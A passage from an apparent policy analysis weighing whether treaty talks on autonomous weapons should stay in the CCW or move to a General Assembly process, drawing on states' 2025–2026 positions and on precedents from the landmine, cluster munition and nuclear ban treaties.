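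The committee approved the text with 163 votes in favour. Just over three weeks later, the Review Conference replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate". The New York vote showed Russia and the United States how few states shared their position, but they could still object in Geneva as easily as before.

Fewer governments have called for a treaty than the 163 that voted in favour, and fewer still appear ready to negotiate one. In May 2025 Stop Killer Robots counted more than 120 states that had publicly affirmed the need for a treaty. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a legally binding ban around the time of the Review Conference. In August 2026 the campaign counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. This last figure is the best guide to how many states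 would join a negotiation based on that text.

Even so, the Assembly gives a vote to states outside the CCW. The Convention has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the governments that voted in favour in 2026 had not joined it. They have reasons to care about the outcome, because armed groups and neighbouring states may acquire these weapons whether or not a government has joined the Convention.

The Assembly can also consider uses of autonomous weapons outside war. The CCW grew out of humanitarian law, while police forces and border guards mostly operate under human rights law. Stop Killer Robots argued in New York that both bodies of law must guide any new rules. The 2025 resolution affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons but does not specify what police may do with them.

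None of the four texts mandates negotiations in the General Assembly or at a separate conference. A majority of the Assembly could have voted for such negotiations, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban, but Mexico and the other sponsors of the 2025 text kept any future negotiations in the CCW. Because states have not yet voted on whether to hold a treaty conference in New York, the large majorities for these texts do not show how many would support one.

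## The case for keeping the talks in the CCW, and how well it holds

Every government that raised the choice of forum at the September 2026 Preparatory Committee wanted the work to continue under the CCW, but their aims for it differed widely. Their speeches are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026) and its record of the following day.

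### What the CCW's defenders want

Russia wants no new law on autonomous weapons. It called the CCW the best platform and said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. In Russia's view, a body that decides by consensus has to weigh states' defence needs against humanitarian concerns, which Russia said some governments and campaigners often invent. Russia did not spell out the practical point behind this, that an army that relies on a weapon can ignore a ban written by other countries.

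The United States and India want more expert work first. The American delegate said the CCW has the necessary legal, military and technical expertise and "all of the key countries". The United States proposed that governments voluntarily share how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, which could help states draft an instrument. India wanted enough time to continue deliberating, and a forum where states could compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. It also warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research. Neither country said how to tell when the experts had done enough, so this position could lead to a treaty or postpone one indefinitely.

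South Africa, by contrast, asked for a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks. It argued that spreading them over several forums would deepen divisions, and that the CCW brings together states with different security interests and technical capabilities. South Africa helped lead the campaigns for the landmine and nuclear weapons bans, so it has no general objection to treaties made elsewhere. China also said it favoured new rules for emerging military technologies, under a mandate that all parties could accept.

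Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but thought a premature treaty could fail. Its delegate said the treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of building and using autonomous weapons stayed out. Singapore suggested that a new mandate for legal, operational and technical work might resolve the critical differences first. Japan similarly asked for norms that were both universal and effective.

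Brazil's position is close to Mexico's. It considers the CCW the best path to meaningful regulation and wants a new protocol, but it told the committee that this objective "cannot be indefinitely postponed". It ruled out another mandate only for discussion, but did not set a deadline or name another forum. The State of Palestine was more specific, proposing a conference under Article 8(2) of the Convention if the parties could not agree to negotiate.

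The CCW's defenders agree much more on where to hold the talks than on what the talks should achieve. Russia and South Africa both value the presence of the military powers, Russia because those powers can prevent a ban and South Africa because a treaty would need them.

### Is consensus the obstacle?

Panama complained in September that states were using consensus as a veto. The opposing view is that the military powers simply disagree with the majority and would still do so in another forum.

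The decisions of autumn 2026 show how much the voting rule matters. In New York, 163 states urged negotiations despite five opponents. Three weeks later in Geneva, where decisions require consensus, objections were enough to remove the word "negotiate". Four of the five opponents (Belarus, Israel, Russia and the United States) are also parties to the CCW. A clear majority in Geneva had backed a protocol, so a majority vote would probably have produced a negotiating mandate.

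A treaty conference would not have made Russia or the United States join the resulting treaty. Some of the 163 states that supported the resolution might also have hesitated if it had committed them to a conference without the United States.

The CCW's history is also evidence against blaming the consensus rule alone. The parties adopted the protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war by consensus. The rule can produce law when the major military powers want it or will at least accept it.

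The elements agreed in September 2026 are the best recent evidence for keeping the talks in the CCW. A year earlier, according to SIPRI, states were still arguing over whether to describe these weapons as "lethal", with China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisting on the word. Rival powers then accepted a common description and a requirement of control and human judgment. A conference without those powers could have written stronger language, but would not have had their agreement to it.

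However, that agreement was easier to reach because the elements are not binding and states had dropped passages that Mexico, Brazil and others regretted losing. States did not reach similar agreement at the November conference, when they considered a text that might create obligations.

Consensus also lets disputes unrelated to autonomous weapons stop the work. Brazil noted in November 2025 that procedural disputes had prevented the parties' annual meeting from discussing substance for the third year in a row. That year's meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. One dispute concerns non-governmental organisations. In September 2026 Russia accepted the Preparatory Committee's rules of procedure only on the understanding that these organisations would not accuse any state party. The European Union complained that incendiary weapons, the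 subject of an existing protocol, were no longer on the agenda. A forum that could vote would be able to settle such disputes and move on.

Mexico conceded part of the opposing case in its reply. It asked the Review Conference to improve the Convention's procedures as well as its norms, but added that the system's effectiveness also depends on states' political will. The consensus rule is the main reason the majority could not start negotiating a treaty. Even without that rule, a treaty might lack its most important members because the major powers disagree.

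Opinions of the November mandate differ. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Løvold that the outcome called into question "the viability of the current negotiating framework".

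The new talks will test the American argument for more time. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states are to develop the rules by 2028. The argument will prove right if the experts answer the open legal and technical questions and Washington then accepts binding rules, but if Washington then objects on other grounds, more time will not help. States would have to hold a conference that decides by vote, and see who attends, to find out whether a majority could do better.

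### Treaties without the main military powers

Mexico has helped to bypass a consensus forum three times.

| Treaty | Forum it bypassed | Mexico's part | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | The CCW, which restricted anti-personnel mines in 1996 but did not ban them | Core group | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | The CCW, whose 2006 Review Conference agreed only to further expert discussion | Core group | China, India, Israel, Russia, United States |
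| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | The Conference on Disarmament, deadlocked for two decades | Host of a preparatory conference in Nayarit in 2014; co-sponsor of the General Assembly mandate | All nine nuclear-armed states and all NATO members |

Treaty talks outside the CCW have moved quickly. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a landmine ban by the end of 1997, and 122 did. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. A General Assembly conference agreed the nuclear weapons ban after only a few weeks of negotiation in 2017. Singapore abstained in the final vote on that ban, so its doubts about treaties that don't include the states able to make the weapons are not new.

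The landmine treaty has had the largest measurable effect. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than fifty countries once produced anti-personnel mines, but by the mid-2020s only about a dozen still did so or reserved the right to. The treaty even seemed to influence the United States, which announced in 2014 that it would stop using these mines outside the Korean peninsula. But Congress had already halted exports in 1992, before the treaty existed. Washington also dropped the 2014 policy in 2020, restored it in 2022 and then supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

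The parties to the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions, and there are no confirmed reports of any party using cluster munitions since 2008. The last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. But Russia and Ukraine, both outside the treaty, have used them extensively since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023.

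No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear weapons ban, so it has not removed any warheads. China's arsenal more than doubled between 2017 and 2025. Supporters hope the treaty will stigmatise nuclear weapons over time, which is possible but hard to measure.

These results partly reflect who chose to join. A government that sees little use for a weapon gives up little by banning it, so counting destroyed stockpiles overstates what the treaties changed. Recent withdrawals support this reading. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has mined large areas of Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the landmine treaty does not allow a state at war to withdraw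 until the conflict ends.

This strongly supports Singapore's view. A state may renounce a weapon that its likely enemy keeps, but perhaps only until it expects to fight that enemy.

Mexico's side can reasonably reply that states can leave the CCW too, with a year's notice, so negotiating there would not prevent withdrawals. Membership does not guarantee restraint either. Russia belongs to the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which allows mines under conditions such as marking and fencing, but the protocol did little to limit Russia's mining of Ukraine. The Philippines also objected in September to treating autonomous weapons as a matter mainly for the great military powers. Most countries have no plans to build the most advanced systems, but they could buy cheap ones or have them used on their territory. A treaty could restrict that trade even if Russia and the United States stayed out.

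Waiting for the major powers is also risky. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a 2026 commentary from the Canadian research institute CIGI, argues that the United States and China are both abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI in war. That judgement is less certain for China than for the United States, because China supports new rules in the Geneva talks.

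The comparison with landmines fails because autonomous weapons are harder to define and a ban on them would be harder to verify. Inspectors can count and destroy mines. Autonomy often depends on software, so a drone that needs an operator's approval for each attack could choose its own targets after an update. Destroying stockpiles would make little sense if the drones remained legal and only one way of using them was banned. Inspectors who examined the code could not be sure that it would stay the same.

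The landmine treaty also depends on evidence that outsiders can find. Deminers recover mines, doctors treat the victims, and researchers can often identify the manufacturer. An autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may leave identical wreckage, so proving a violation could require records held by the army under suspicion. This is one reason Mexico's wish for traceability matters.

These difficulties would affect a CCW protocol as much as a standalone treaty, so they are not by themselves a reason to stay in Geneva. But they support the American point about expertise. The armies and companies that build these systems know where a workable line between them might run, and negotiators without access to that knowledge could draw it badly.

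The most useful evidence would be how states and companies outside the treaty behave. The treaty would be affecting non-members if manufacturers outside it changed their products to sell to its members, or if allied armies asked the United States to keep a human operator in joint operations. Singapore would be right if only countries with no interest in autonomous weapons joined and the others carried on as before.

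### Does a second track split the rules?

South Korea and India joined South Africa in warning about fragmentation. Two forums could define the weapons differently and set different limits, leaving each state free to follow the weaker rules. They could also compete for diplomats' time, a particular burden for small missions. Russia goes further and attributes a motive to the work in New York. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) repeats the previous year's charge that the General Assembly was undermining existing work, and reports that Russia voted against ten paragraphs of the new resolution.

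Cluster munitions are the best test so far, and both sides can cite the case. In 2006 the CCW's parties would not agree to negotiate on them. In November 2007, nine months after Norway began a separate process, they gave their experts a mandate to negotiate. The timing suggests that outside competition made the major powers more willing to negotiate.

But the two tracks then produced incompatible texts. In 2011 the CCW's Review Conference considered a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones under conditions. The United States, Russia, China and India supported it. Around fifty states, most of which had joined the stricter 2008 treaty, rejected it because they thought it would make the weapons legitimate again. Mexico had proposed a tougher alternative with Austria and Norway. The largest holders accepted no new limits, and this time supporters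 of a ban had used the consensus rule to block the protocol.

Overlapping rules can also work, as they have for landmines. The CCW's 1996 protocol covers several major powers that rejected the 1997 ban, and it still binds the five countries that have left the ban. Without it, those five would have far fewer legal limits on the mines they may now lay. Norway told the Preparatory Committee that the landmine and cluster munitions treaties complement the CCW, and Germany called all three indispensable.

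The talks outside the CCW have not yet produced any rules on autonomous weapons, so they have not created competing rules. Stop Killer Robots described the 2025 resolution that Mexico sponsored as an attempt to show complementarity with the expert group. The group adopted its elements sixteen months after the New York consultations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that talks elsewhere would wreck those in Geneva. This does not show that the New York talks helped, because no one can observe what the group would have done without them, and the October vote did not persuade Russia to accept negotiations in November.

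Fragmentation may not be the main concern of every state that raises it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the two countries opposed two other General Assembly resolutions on military uses of AI in 2025. Those resolutions called for cooperation on the technology's dangers and did not set up a rival treaty negotiation. Their opposition to a second track is hard to separate from their opposition to decisions they cannot block. South Africa's concern about fragmentation is more credible because it wants the negotiations that Russia and the United States resist.

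A standalone process could reduce the danger by adopting the September 2026 description of autonomous weapons word for word, so that the two forums at least regulated the same weapons. It would be harder to avoid a repeat of 2011, when one group's minimum was unacceptable to the other. If states open such a process before 2028 and the drafts in Geneva soon include new offers from the powers, that would suggest the pressure was working, as it seems to have done in 2007. If the powers instead stopped attending, or wrote a weaker text that the treaty's supporters rejected, South Africa's warning would have been justified.
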